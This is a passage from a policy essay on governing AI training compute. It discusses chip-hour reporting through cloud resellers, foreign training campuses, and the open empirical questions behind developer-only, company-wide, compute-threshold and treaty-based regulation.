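BSA objected in 2024 that American providers can't see into a reseller's systems to judge whether it is preventing misuse. That is a reason to put the check on the company that deals directly with the developer. In this chain, Google would identify OpenAI and report its chip-hours, and CoreWeave would report that it supplies Google and from which site. If Google also had to tell CoreWeave which customer was using the machines, CoreWeave could report the final user too, but it competes with Google and would learn about Google's business.

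#### The foreign campus

The answers differ most over this case. They differ less if an American lab does the training, because American law can reach both the lab and its cloud company. A cluster of 50,000 Blackwells is far too large to hide from satellites, so the problem is legal authority over the training run.

If the host state's own company trains the model and runs the cluster, a US law covering only developers would have little force unless the company wanted American customers. Regulating the whole company would be no easier, since it would in effect be the state. A register would depend on the government's honesty, although American export records would show how many chips it had received. The remaining options would be restricting the supply of further chips or negotiating a treaty.

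### Where the answers disagree

All five leave the work of making a model safe to its developer, even when a state must answer for the result. They disagree on three factual questions.

The case for holding only developers responsible depends on their reports being reliable. Nobody has good evidence on whether they are, because no government has had an independent way to check them, and a false report would probably have gone unnoticed. A regulator could test the reports by comparing a year of cloud companies' chip-hour records with developers' totals, though only a large gap would be informative.

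Whether compute thresholds or company-wide regulation works better depends on where dangerous capabilities first appear. If they keep appearing at the few companies that spend billions, Ball and Ramakrishnan's test will cover them with less argument over how to count compute. If they appear at medium-sized labs that train one large model, a compute threshold will work better. Neither would cover small models from small companies, so regulators would have to test those models directly. Test results for new models, listed with each developer's spending and training compute, would help settle the question.

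Whether registers and treaties can work depends on how much computing power a state could hide. The 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes from one open study that included few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters. A trial in which one government hid some clusters and another searched for them would give a more reliable figure. It would also show whether chip sales records can make up for what satellites miss.
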